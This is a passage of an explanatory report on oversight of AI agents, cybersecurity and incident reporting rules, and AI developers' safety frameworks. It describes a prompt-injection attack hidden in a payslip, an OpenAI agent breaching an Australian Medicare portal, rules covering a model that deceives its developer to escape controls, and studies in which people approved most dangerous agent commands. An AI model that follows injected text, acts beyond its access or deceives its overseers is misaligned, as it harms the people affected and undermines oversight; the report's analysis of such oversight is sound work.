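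The pace of checks matters as well as their total number. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, or about four hours per working day. If an agent takes 400 actions in four hours and the developer checks each one, a new check comes up every 36 seconds. If each check takes 30 seconds, the developer has six seconds before the next one.

Agents can still save time overall. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 83 per cent of developers said agents reduced their workload, but 63 per cent found at least five of ten supervision tasks very or extremely demanding. A manager who counts only the hours saved will probably give people too many agents to supervise.

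### Which actions a person should check

Suppose an AI agent takes 400 actions a day, and 20 of them are irreversible. An office could have someone approve every action, check a random sample afterwards, limit what the agent can do, or require approval only for the 20 irreversible actions.

A person who must approve each action has a chance to stop any mistake, but people seem to miss many of them. Yan's participants let through about 40 per cent of the unwanted actions in a session of only 18 decisions, and Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands. Neither study involved trained staff with real responsibilities, who might do better.

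Checking a random tenth of the actions at two minutes each would take 80 minutes. A single harmful action would have a 90 per cent chance of being left out of the sample, and a check made afterwards couldn't prevent it. Sampling is much better at finding repeated mistakes. If the agent makes the same error in 20 actions, the sample has a 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88 per cent, chance of including at least one of them. These are only calculations, which assume that the reviewer recognises the error, and none of these studies tested sampling at work. Sampling would also require action logs, which most developers don't keep.

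Once in place, limits on an agent's permissions don't depend on anyone's attention. An agent that has no access to the payment system can't stop a payment. Just over half of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues restricted their agents' access. But limits can also block useful work, and people seem reluctant to commit to them in advance.

Yan saw this reluctance in a second group, who set rules for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. For each kind they could choose "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 81 per cent of the rules and then approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions they were asked about. As a result, this group blocked only about 40 per cent of unwanted actions, a smaller share than the group that decided on each action individually. The "never" rules blocked all 31 of the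 unwanted actions they covered. Yan assigned some later participants only to this group, so assignment wasn't fully random.

Requiring approval only for irreversible actions would take 40 minutes a day, at two minutes per request. This fits what many users want, as 65 per cent of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues wanted the agent to check with them before it changed critical, live or security-sensitive code. The results from Yan's third group don't support the hope that people who get fewer requests will read them more carefully. An automated reviewer handled eight routine actions and referred the other ten to the participants, including all seven unwanted ones. The participants blocked 54 per cent of the unwanted actions, no better than people who had to approve all 18. A reduction from 18 requests to ten may be too small to matter, and one from 400 to 20 could have a different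 effect.

Somebody also has to decide which actions are irreversible. Deleting a file is easy to undo if there is a backup, but reading a claimant's medical record can't be undone, even though it changes nothing in the system. Software can help classify actions, but it makes mistakes. A program that Yan tested, which classified tools by their descriptions, failed to stop 14 per cent of the tools that a ban should have covered.

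*Hedwig* (2026), a system for adjusting how often coding agents consult their users, began with a survey of 21 experienced users. Eleven preferred to check at key milestones, and only two wanted to hear from the agent solely when something risky or unexpected happened.

Checking an agent's work at milestones can save time because small risks of error add up over many steps. An agent with a 95 per cent chance of getting each step right will get 20 in a row right only about 36 per cent of the time. A user who checks only at the end may have to search through all 20 steps and have the agent redo most of them. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) developed a method for timing checks to minimise total task time, and tested it with 48 people and simulated agents. Tasks took 13.5 per cent less time than with a single check at the end, and 81 per cent of participants preferred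 the intermediate checks. The method assumes that the agent can redo a faulty step, so it doesn't suit steps that must be right the first time.

| Arrangement | Checking time for 400 actions | Evidence in favour | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 3 hours 20 minutes at 30 seconds each | People blocked 60 per cent of unwanted actions in a short simulation, but only 14 per cent of dangerous commands in another test | Whether trained staff do better at work |
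| Check a random tenth afterwards | 1 hour 20 minutes at 2 minutes each | Arithmetic only | Whether reviewers find errors and agents then make fewer |
| Limit permissions | None per action, but time to set and revise the limits | "Never" rules blocked every unwanted action they covered | How much useful work the limits prevent |
| Approve only irreversible actions | 40 minutes at 2 minutes each | Many users want it | Whether fewer requests get more careful answers |
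| Check at milestones | Depends on the task | Faster than one check at the end, and more popular | Whether it prevents harm |

An office can combine these arrangements. The benefits office could let its agent read claims and draft letters, but give it no means of sending a rejection or stopping a payment. The clerk would again make one decision per file, and would still need about 20 minutes to make it properly.

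## How cybersecurity duties and incident reporting are carried out

A claimant could send the benefits office a payslip with an instruction to approve the claim, hidden in white text on a white background. A clerk would not see the instruction, but an AI agent reading the payslip might follow it. Security researchers call this attack prompt injection. The damage is small if the agent can only draft letters. But someone who steals an administrator's password could give the agent access to the payment system, even if the model reliably ignores hidden instructions.

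NIS2 and Article 15 of the AI Act cover different parts of this work. NIS2, which is already in force, deals with an organisation's networks, accounts and suppliers. It may not cover the benefits office, because each member state decides whether to include local authorities. Article 15, which doesn't apply yet, deals with the design of high-risk AI systems. Most of the evidence on practice is therefore about ordinary security, which protects AI systems as well as other systems.

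Much of that evidence comes from three surveys. *NIS Investments 2025* (Philippou, Komzaite-Kraujale and Skritaite, 2025), produced for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, covers organisations in the sectors NIS2 treats as most critical. The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), from DSIT, the UK's technology ministry, covers the United Kingdom. The third is a yearly study of organisations that have suffered a data breach, sponsored by IBM (2026).

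| Survey | Who took part | Period | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philippou and colleagues | 1,080 organisations in all 27 EU countries, 83 per cent of them large | May to August 2025 | Organisations volunteered and described their own practice |
| DSIT | 2,112 businesses and 1,085 charities, chosen at random | August to December 2025 | NIS2 does not apply in the UK, and most of its businesses are tiny |
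| IBM | 602 organisations that had suffered a breach | Breaches from March 2025 to February 2026 | No comparison with organisations that avoided a breach, and IBM sells security products |

### Knowing what there is to protect

NIS2 requires organisations to manage their assets, which in practice means keeping a list of equipment, software and data. Article 15 doesn't require a list, but organisations need to know which models they are running to protect them. In the UK, 29 per cent of all businesses and 70 per cent of large ones had a list of their critical assets.

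AI makes such lists harder to keep, because an employee can start using a chatbot without buying or installing anything. Security staff call this "shadow AI". The trade publication ComplexDiscovery examines the IBM report in detail in *Policy without control* (2026). It says that 43 per cent of the breached organisations reported a security incident involving shadow AI, but only 29 per cent regularly checked for unapproved AI tools. Organisations that don't check will miss some incidents, so the true share in this sample may be higher than 43 per cent.

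IBM's most quoted governance figure is that 68 per cent of breached organisations had no AI governance policy in place. This includes 33 per cent that were still writing one and 35 per cent that had none at all. The year before, the total was 63 per cent, with 22 per cent writing one and 41 per cent with none at all. The total therefore rose even though the share with none at all fell. IBM studies a different set of organisations each year, so the change may not mean that any of them changed their practices.

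The 68 per cent figure can't be generalised to all organisations. The researchers chose the sample by judgement and believe it over-represents organisations with more mature security. Every organisation in it had also suffered a breach. These two features could bias the figure in opposite directions.

### Limiting access

NIS2 requires policies on who may use which systems and, where appropriate, multi-factor authentication, in which users give a second proof of identity, such as a code on a phone. Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to withstand outsiders' attempts to alter them, so controlling access to the model and its data also matters under that article.

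DSIT found that 73 per cent of UK businesses restricted administrator rights to particular people, but only 47 per cent used two-factor authentication. Among large businesses the figures were 96 and 90 per cent. The second measure included any business that used two-factor authentication on at least one network or application, so a business it counted might still protect its AI service with only a password.

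IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) reports that 40 per cent of the breached organisations used access controls on AI models and data. About 21 per cent had suffered an attack on an AI model or application, and 92 per cent of those lacked proper AI access controls.

These figures seem to show that access controls work extremely well. Of the 602 organisations, about 241 used the controls and 126 had an AI-related breach. If only 8 per cent of those 126, or about ten, had proper controls, the rate of AI-related breaches would be about 4 per cent (10 ÷ 241) with controls and about 32 per cent (116 ÷ 361) without them.

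But the two questions probably measured different things. An organisation might report using access controls but say after an attack that they weren't "proper" ones. People who know an attack succeeded are likely to judge their earlier defences harshly. Access controls are still a sensible precaution, but the survey can't show that they reduce the risk eightfold. The same caution applies to last year's figure, that 97 per cent of organisations with an AI-related breach lacked these controls (IBM, 2025).

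AI agents also need their own accounts to open files and use other software. According to ComplexDiscovery, only 46 per cent of the breached organisations secured the credentials of machines and agents in their AI work. An agent's account can be more dangerous than a clerk's because it may reach several systems at once and nobody notices if it logs in at night.

### Checking suppliers

NIS2 requires organisations to consider the security of their direct suppliers, including how carefully those suppliers develop software. Article 15 of the EU AI Act also covers model poisoning, where the tampered component comes from a supplier.

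Nine in ten of the organisations that Philippou and colleagues surveyed had at least one control for supplier risk. The most common was requiring suppliers to meet security standards or hold certificates (63 per cent). Fewer assessed or audited their suppliers (54 per cent) or put security requirements in contracts (48 per cent).

Only 15 per cent of UK businesses had formally reviewed the risks from their immediate suppliers. The gap between the UK and EU surveys is mostly due to the size of the organisations sampled. The figure for large UK businesses was 48 per cent, close to the 54 per cent in the EU sample of mostly large organisations, even though NIS2 applied only to the EU organisations. The surveys' questions differ too much for a precise comparison, but the results give little sign that NIS2 had greatly changed how organisations check suppliers by mid-2025.

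Suppliers' answers to the ENISA survey suggest that buyers should do more than collect certificates. Among the companies that manage other organisations' IT, 43 per cent had not tested their own security in the past year, and some 45 per cent took more than three months to fix critical flaws in critical systems. A benefits office that outsources its security to such a company may have a server that stays open to attack for months, even if the contract promises prompt repairs.

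Buyers don't always act on the security weaknesses they find. One medium-sized UK business told DSIT's interviewers that it had adopted a new customer database even after pointing out that the database didn't support multi-factor authentication.

### Fixing known flaws

NIS2 requires organisations to handle vulnerabilities (software flaws that attackers can exploit) but does not set a deadline in days for doing so. Half of the organisations in the ENISA survey named vulnerability handling among the hardest NIS2 requirements to implement.

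When asked how long they took on average to fix critical flaws in critical systems, 8 per cent of respondents said a week or less, 31 per cent said up to a month, 32 per cent said up to three months and 28 per cent said longer. The other 1 per cent had no fixed time or didn't track it. The report's text puts the share that took a month or longer at 63 per cent, but the figures in its chart add up to 60. Small and medium-sized organisations were slower, with 51 per cent taking over three months.

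Many of these organisations had a legal duty to do better, but some had good reasons for delaying patches. A hospital can't restart the computer that runs a scanner whenever a patch arrives, and a hasty patch can break a working system. More than a quarter of the organisations said old or specialised equipment was their main obstacle to carrying out NIS2.

In the UK, 73 per cent of large businesses had a policy to apply security updates within 14 days. EU figures suggest that such a policy may be a poor guide to how quickly organisations apply updates. In the EU survey, whose respondents were mostly large organisations, only 39 per cent said they fixed even critical flaws within a month. However, these figures come from different surveys, and nobody seems to have asked the same organisations about both their policy and their practice.

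Security testing also differs by organisation size. In the EU sample, 24 per cent of large organisations and 63 per cent of small and medium-sized ones had carried out no security assessment in the past year. The overall figure was about 30 per cent, largely because large organisations made up 83 per cent of the sample. If half the organisations had been small or medium-sized, it would have been about 44 per cent.

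### What Anthropic's ledger shows about repairs

AI has made software flaws much easier to find. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which uses its Claude models to search widely used software for vulnerabilities. The project reports them privately to the people who maintain the software, who are often volunteers. It also keeps a public ledger, but withholds the details of each flaw until the maintainers have had time to fix it.

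In November 2026, Infosecurity Magazine reported on a critical review of this ledger by the security firm VulnCheck, in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. That puts the share marked as fixed at 4 per cent of the 5,083 total, which looks very low.

A dashboard that Anthropic (2026) publishes beside the ledger gives different numbers for 2 November:

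| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude identified | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The dashboard and the ledger list almost the same number of reported flaws, but the dashboard has nearly three times as many fixes, which would make the rate 12 per cent. In an earlier review for VulnCheck, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) found a similar discrepancy, with 202 fixes in the ledger and 421 on the dashboard. Anthropic had updated the ledger only in occasional batches, which may explain part of the difference. VulnCheck sells vulnerability information, but anyone can check this discrepancy.

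Even a correct count of fixes wouldn't give a simple repair rate, because maintainers have had much longer to fix some flaws than others. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 patches, according to a message published on the mailing list of Openwall (2026), a software security project. At least two-thirds of the flaws in the November total must therefore have reached maintainers after that date, some of them only days before the count. A flaw that is still open a few days after being reported shouldn't be counted as a failure.

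Even if all 629 patches had gone to flaws reported by 22 May, only about 39 per cent of those flaws would have been fixed more than five months later. The true share is probably lower, since some patches must have gone to flaws reported after that date. Time therefore explains only part of the backlog.

The total also includes reports that may never need a fix. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 findings to maintainers without an outside firm's review, and warns that these may include false alarms. Even a "confirmed" flaw may be one the maintainer already knows about or has decided not to fix, perhaps because no attacker could reach that part of the code. Garrity cites Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer tool curl. Of the five flaws Claude reported in curl, three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug, and one was a real vulnerability.

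The meaning of a repair rate also depends on how severe the flaws are. A maintainer who fixes the ten worst flaws and leaves 90 trivial ones may have done the job properly, but would have a repair rate of only 10 per cent. Among flaws that both Claude and maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5 per cent critical or high, while maintainers gave only 51.3 per cent those ratings.

Some errors have the opposite effect. Maintainers may fix a flaw without telling Anthropic, and as of Garrity's review they had patched 18 of the published flaws before Anthropic reported them. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) adds that some totals fell in November because many reports turned out to be duplicates. Removing duplicates raises the apparent repair rate without any additional repairs.

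A fairer measure would count how many of the serious flaws reported in one month had a patch after 90 days. It would still not show whether the patches had been installed. A patch protects the benefits office only after somebody installs it, and more than a quarter of the EU organisations took over three months to do that.

The main constraint at most of these stages is how much work people can do. Anthropic says that human review limits how many flaws it can report, and VulnCheck has heard from company security teams and open-source maintainers that reports are overwhelming them. Companies with paid staff can respond faster. In its first update on the project, Anthropic noted that a release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual. A volunteer who maintains a small library in the evenings can't do the same, and the benefits office may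 not know that it depends on that library.

### How machine-learning teams treat attacks on models

Ordinary patches don't remove every weakness in an AI system. If an attacker can make a model misread an image by changing it slightly, the developers may have to retrain the model, filter its inputs or accept some risk. Article 15 requires providers to address such attacks "where appropriate", which leaves them to decide how much defence a system needs.

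Interviews suggest that many teams had barely begun to secure their machine-learning systems. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed people at 28 organisations for a 2020 paper, "Adversarial Machine Learning: Industry Perspectives". Twenty-five said they lacked the right tools to secure these systems. Lukas Bieringer and colleagues (2022) interviewed 15 practitioners, who often confused attacks on models with ordinary security threats. The practitioners also considered the security of whole workflows, whereas academic research mostly focused on single models.

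Lack of knowledge isn't the only reason. Jaron Mink and colleagues interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers for the 2023 paper "Security is not my field, I'm a stats major". The interviewees found it hard to judge how likely an attack was, and their employers gave them little reason to spend time on defences that could delay a product. In a survey of 139 practitioners published the same year, Kathrin Grosse and colleagues found that organisations had more defences if they had already faced threats or expected to become a target.

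These studies are small and predate the wide use of AI agents, so practice may well have improved. More recent UK figures are not very encouraging, though. In late 2025, 31 per cent of businesses were using, adopting or considering AI, and only 24 per cent of these had security practices for it. The share could be higher among the 21 per cent of all businesses that had adopted AI, because those only considering it have nothing to secure yet. But even if every business with such practices had adopted AI, the share would be only about 35 per cent (0.24 × 31 ÷ 21).

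Putting ordinary security first may be a reasonable choice. In the IBM study, the most common causes of AI-related breaches were compromised plug-ins, applications or connections to other software, and badly configured cloud services (27 per cent each). Attacks on the model itself can still be expensive, with prompt injection costing an average of $5.89 million, compared with $4.37 million for compromised connections. If the percentages refer to the roughly 126 organisations with an AI-related breach, even the most common causes involved only about 34 organisations each, so the averages could easily change from year to year.

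### Noticing that something has happened

NIS2 requires organisations to be able to detect and handle incidents, and Article 15 calls for measures to detect attacks on high-risk systems. In the UK, 48 per cent of businesses used security monitoring tools or watched user activity. The share among large businesses was 91 per cent.

Surveys include only the breaches that somebody noticed. In the UK, 69 per cent of large businesses reported a breach, compared with 42 per cent of businesses with fewer than ten staff. Large businesses may attract more attacks or be better at spotting them. In IBM's sample, organisations took an average of 247 days to identify and contain a breach.

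AI agents make incidents harder to investigate because they act through valid accounts. If the benefits office's agent downloads 10,000 claims after reading a poisoned payslip, the network log shows an authorised user opening files. To work out what happened, the office would need a record of what the agent read and did. Few of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues kept such records.

Many organisations also have no practised response to incidents. A quarter of UK businesses, and 76 per cent of large ones, had a formal incident plan, but DSIT's interviews suggest that most plans were incomplete or untested. One large manufacturer said its plan was "not fully documented and has not been tested". An untested plan can fail because of a small error, such as listing a security manager who left last year.

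### When the reporting clock starts

Laws on incident reporting give organisations between 24 hours and 15 days to report, but the actual deadline depends on when that period starts. Article 15 of the AI Act has no reporting rule, but a separate article normally gives providers of high-risk systems up to 15 days to report a serious incident. The Paypers describes the two American state laws for developers of the most advanced models in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

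| Rule | What starts the clock | Time limit | Which incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 | The organisation becomes aware of a significant incident | 24 hours for an early warning, 72 hours for a fuller notification, and normally a month after that for a final report | Those that cause, or could cause, severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others |
| GDPR | The organisation becomes aware of a personal data breach | 72 hours | All, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk |
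| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | The developer learns of the incident or determines that it occurred (see below) | 72 hours | "Critical safety incidents" |
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | The developer discovers the incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | "Critical safety incidents" |

These reporting deadlines start only after an organisation notices an incident. An organisation that takes eight months to notice a breach can still meet a 24-hour deadline, and no deadline applies if it never notices. The rule is reasonable because organisations can't report what they don't know, but it means punctual reports don't show that an organisation has good security.

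The meaning of "aware" is also open to dispute. Under European guidance on the GDPR, an organisation is aware once it is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data. In a case involving Twitter, staff at the American parent company concluded by 3 January 2019 that a software bug might be a personal data breach. They forgot to inform the data protection officer, who found out on 7 January. Twitter's Irish company, which was legally responsible, notified the regulator on 8 January and argued that its 72 hours had begun on 7 January. The Irish regulator decided that the company should have been aware by 3 January at the latest and fined it. Under this reading, slow internal communication doesn't extend a company's deadline.

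New York changed when its 72-hour reporting period starts while writing its law. Under the bill that legislators passed in June 2025, the period started when a developer learned of an incident or of facts that gave it a reasonable belief that one had occurred. In the official summary of the revised version, which the governor announced that December, the period starts when the developer *determines* that an incident occurred. Under that wording, a developer could investigate for two weeks before concluding that an incident occurred, then report it three days later. The effect will depend on how strictly the state treats a developer that delays its conclusion.

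### How serious an incident must be

Organisations also have to decide whether an incident counts as "significant" or "critical". NIS2 covers incidents that *could* cause severe disruption, so a near miss can be reportable. The directive sets no numerical threshold for "severe" in most sectors, so a power company and a town hall may interpret it very differently. For cloud services and certain other digital businesses, the European Commission has set thresholds, including a direct financial loss of more than €500,000 or 5 per cent of yearly turnover, whichever is lower.

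A fixed threshold is easier to check, but finding out whether an incident has crossed it takes time. The benefits office might know within an hour that its agent has opened the wrong files, but need a week to learn how many claimants were affected. NIS2's reporting stages are meant to solve this problem. In the early warning, the office reports little more than that something serious has happened, and it can correct the details later.

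California defines a "critical safety incident" narrowly. The definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk, as well as theft of, tampering with or loss of control over a model if this results in death or injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A catastrophic risk is roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. New York's revised law largely follows California's.

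This means developers don't have to report trivial errors, and a short list of serious incidents may get more attention than a long list of minor ones. But an agent can break into someone else's computer system without coming close to these thresholds.

### The breach of an Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) that the government didn't learn of the breach until September. The prime minister said the breach's direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

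The government must have found out about the breach between 63 and 121 days after it happened, depending on the exact dates. This is far longer than 72 hours or 15 days. But a legal deadline would have run only from when OpenAI knew what its agent had done, so the dates alone can't show how late a report would have been.

It is unclear whether either American law would have required a report. New York's law had not yet taken effect. California's SB 53 was in force, but an intrusion with minor effects probably doesn't meet its definition of a reportable incident unless the agent also deceived OpenAI in a way that pointed to a much larger danger. Even a prompt report under SB 53 would have gone to California's Office of Emergency Services, which would have done little to help an Australian official secure a portal.

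Breach laws usually put the duty to report on the organisation whose systems or data are affected. Australia's privacy law, for example, requires an organisation that holds personal information to notify affected people and the regulator when a breach is likely to cause serious harm. This works when the victim finds out first, but the developer of an AI agent may find out earlier because it has the agent's logs, while the victim sees only some unusual traffic or nothing at all. A rule could address this by requiring developers to tell the owner of the affected system promptly, whatever the scale of the harm, because the owner can usually judge much better than the developer whether the effects were minor.

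### Late and missing reports under older laws

Some places have required organisations to report data breaches for more than two decades, so there is some evidence of how organisations behave. DSIT found that 40 per cent of UK businesses that noticed a breach or attack in the past year told someone outside the business about the most disruptive one, though some of these told only their IT supplier.

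Most incidents were phishing (fraudulent messages) and the typical cost was nothing, so the 60 per cent of businesses that did not report had not necessarily broken the law. When businesses explained why they had not reported, 72 per cent said the incident wasn't significant enough. That was probably true in most cases, but it also shows how much reporting depends on an organisation's own view of what is significant. DSIT's interviewers found that many organisations used informal definitions of what they needed to report.

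Not knowing whom to tell was a less common reason for not reporting, given by 10% of the businesses that stayed silent. One small charity that had paid a fraudulent invoice explained, "I didn't know I had to report it." Only about a third of UK businesses had written guidance on when to report incidents to outsiders, and this gap is one of the easiest problems in the field to fix.

Deliberate concealment is harder to study, but there are proven cases. In November 2016, Uber discovered that hackers had copied the data of 57 million riders and drivers. It paid them $100,000 through a programme that normally rewards researchers for reporting bugs, and told neither regulators nor the people affected for about a year. Paying for a bug report doesn't require a breach notification, so Uber benefited from labelling the payment that way.

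"Do Firms Underreport Information on Cyber-Attacks?" (2018), by Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne, compared cyber-attacks that American listed companies had disclosed themselves with attacks that companies had withheld and outsiders later revealed. Share prices fell by about 0.7 per cent in the month of discovery for the disclosed attacks and by about 3.6 per cent for the withheld ones. The researchers concluded that managers tended to withhold the more serious attacks, which are the most important ones for a reporting law to cover.

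Some of the larger fall may have been investors' reaction to the concealment rather than to the attack itself. The sample includes withheld attacks only if someone outside the company found out about them, so it can't show how many stayed secret.

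## How AI developers carry out their own safety policies

The benefits office can restrict its agent and replace a stolen password, but it can't find out whether the underlying model would help somebody attack a power station. Only the developer can test for that thoroughly, and it mostly follows rules it wrote itself. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which risks it tests for and what it does when a model reaches certain thresholds.

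### From a threshold to a decision

Frameworks differ in detail, but most of them involve the same five steps.

| Step | What the developer does | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | Names an ability that would make a model much more dangerous, such as greatly speeding up AI research | The wording leaves room to argue about whether a model has crossed it |
| Test | Measures how close a model is to the threshold | Models do so well on the test that it can no longer rule the ability out |
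| Decision | Executives judge whether the model has crossed the threshold and whether to continue | The same executives need the revenue from the model |
| Safeguard | Tightens security, adds monitoring, limits access or delays release | The safeguard has a hole that nobody notices |
| Record | Publishes an account of the tests and the decision | Readers get the conclusion without the evidence |

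Anthropic's second risk report, which covers February to July 2026, includes examples of two of these failures. According to ai.rud.is's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's best tests of whether models could automate AI research had stopped being informative because the models did too well on them. Anthropic also disclosed that it had overlooked a gap in one of its classifiers (automated filters) for eleven months, and it revised its assessment of chemical and biological risks as a result. Outsiders know about the gap only because Anthropic disclosed it, so a developer that looked less carefully or published less would appear safer.

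At OpenAI and Anthropic, executives make the decisions under the company's safety policy. Under the framework OpenAI issued in April 2025, a Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board can reverse the decision. The advisory group has no veto, like most of the AI governance roles in the survey of 351 organisations. Anthropic's 2024 policy gave the decision to the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer".

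Outsiders can read a developer's safety framework and the safety report that comes with a new model, but they normally can't see the full test results, the advice executives received or the objections of staff. The developer can also change the framework. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its framework, most of which dated from 2023, when many of the dangers it describes were still theoretical.

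### Scoring companies on their promises to the White House

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined them in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to have people attack their models to find dangers, to protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), to mark AI-generated content and to report publicly on what their models could do.

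*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the commitments, using documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. A company earned a point if its documents sufficiently showed that it had done what it promised, and no point if they didn't or if the researchers found no document. For "empowering trust and safety teams", for example, a company had to name such a team and show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to act. Only Google and Inflection earned that point.

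| Company | Share of the 30 indicators |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% |
| IBM | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50% |
| Cohere | 43% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% |
| Apple | 13% |

The average score was 53 per cent. Protection of model weights scored lowest of the eight commitments, though the paper gives two averages for it, 17 per cent in the summary and 22.9 per cent in the results. The 17 per cent figure must be right, because the average can't have exceeded 21 per cent. With three indicators for each of 16 companies, there were 48 possible points. Eleven companies earned none, and the other five earned at most two each, for a total of no more than ten.

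A company may keep a promise without publishing the evidence. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies never agreed to publish anything, and they have good reasons not to disclose how they guard model weights. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that companies could often disclose more without harming themselves, since at least one company met each of the three security indicators. That is a fair argument for more disclosure, but a score of zero still doesn't show that a company broke its promise. This is similar to the null compliance that researchers found in New York, except that here everyone knows which companies made the promise.

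The scores can also be too high. Companies that make no audio or image models got full points for marking such content. Four of Palantir's 11 points came from these indicators, and excluding them would lower its score from 37 to 27 per cent (7 of 26). The researchers also gave companies credit for a constructive step even when another of their practices worked against the same goal. Meta earned its child-protection point for its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

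Scoring also took a lot of judgement. The two scorers initially agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 76 per cent, which the researchers call substantial. But about half the final scores were points and half were zeros, so two people guessing at random would have agreed about half the time. All the researchers discussed the remaining cases until they settled on a score, and published their reasons for every one.

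OpenAI's 83 per cent therefore means that the researchers found satisfactory documents for 25 of 30 indicators. Developers do much worse when they are graded on whether their safety measures are good enough. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, graded seven developers and gave none of them better than a C+. It also sent the companies a questionnaire, which can cover practices they haven't published, but the answers are the companies' own accounts.

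### What California makes developers publish

California's SB 53 turned some of these promises into legal duties in January 2026. Companies that develop the most powerful models and have yearly revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise their assessment of catastrophic risks and the part outside evaluators played in it. They can remove trade secrets and security details if they describe what kind of information they removed and why. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

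In an early dispute over the wording of a framework, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI in February 2026 of breaking SB 53. It said OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without the safeguards that OpenAI's framework required for models with "high" cybersecurity capability. OpenAI replied that it had complied. It considered the wording ambiguous and said the safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also work autonomously for long periods.

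Before SB 53, if a developer departed from its safety framework, a watchdog could at most accuse it of breaking a promise. The law made such a departure a possible violation and gave watchdogs the documents to compare. But the risk of a fine also gives developers a reason to promise less or to word their promises vaguely.

Which models a policy covers matters as much here as which systems the rules covered for hiring software. OpenAI has written a separate governance framework for SB 53 and the EU's AI Act. Its risk assessment process covers released models and, "in some cases", the risk that models used inside the company will circumvent oversight. The process seems largely to exclude models still in training, yet several of the most serious incidents of 2026 happened during training or testing.

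### Anthropic's "factor of 2"

In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research a great deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, also read a private version. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

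METR used the private figures to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 on one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than the public wording, "less than two". That wording was accurate if the true figure was 1.97, but readers could not have known how close the figure was to two, or that Anthropic itself was unsure whether it was above or below two.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion on the same risk, and Anthropic planned changes in response.

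According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and interviewed about 15 employees for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

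The estimate is uncertain. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and that including other developers' models lowers it to 1.4.

METR's main estimate also measures something slightly different from Anthropic's public claim. METR compared the current pace with an earlier one, while Anthropic's claim, as reported in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), compared research with AI to research without it. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI would have added 0.8, and the pace without AI would be 1.2. AI would then have sped up research by a factor of 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7. METR's estimate therefore doesn't refute Anthropic's claim. There are stronger grounds for criticising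 Anthropic over what it left out of the public version.

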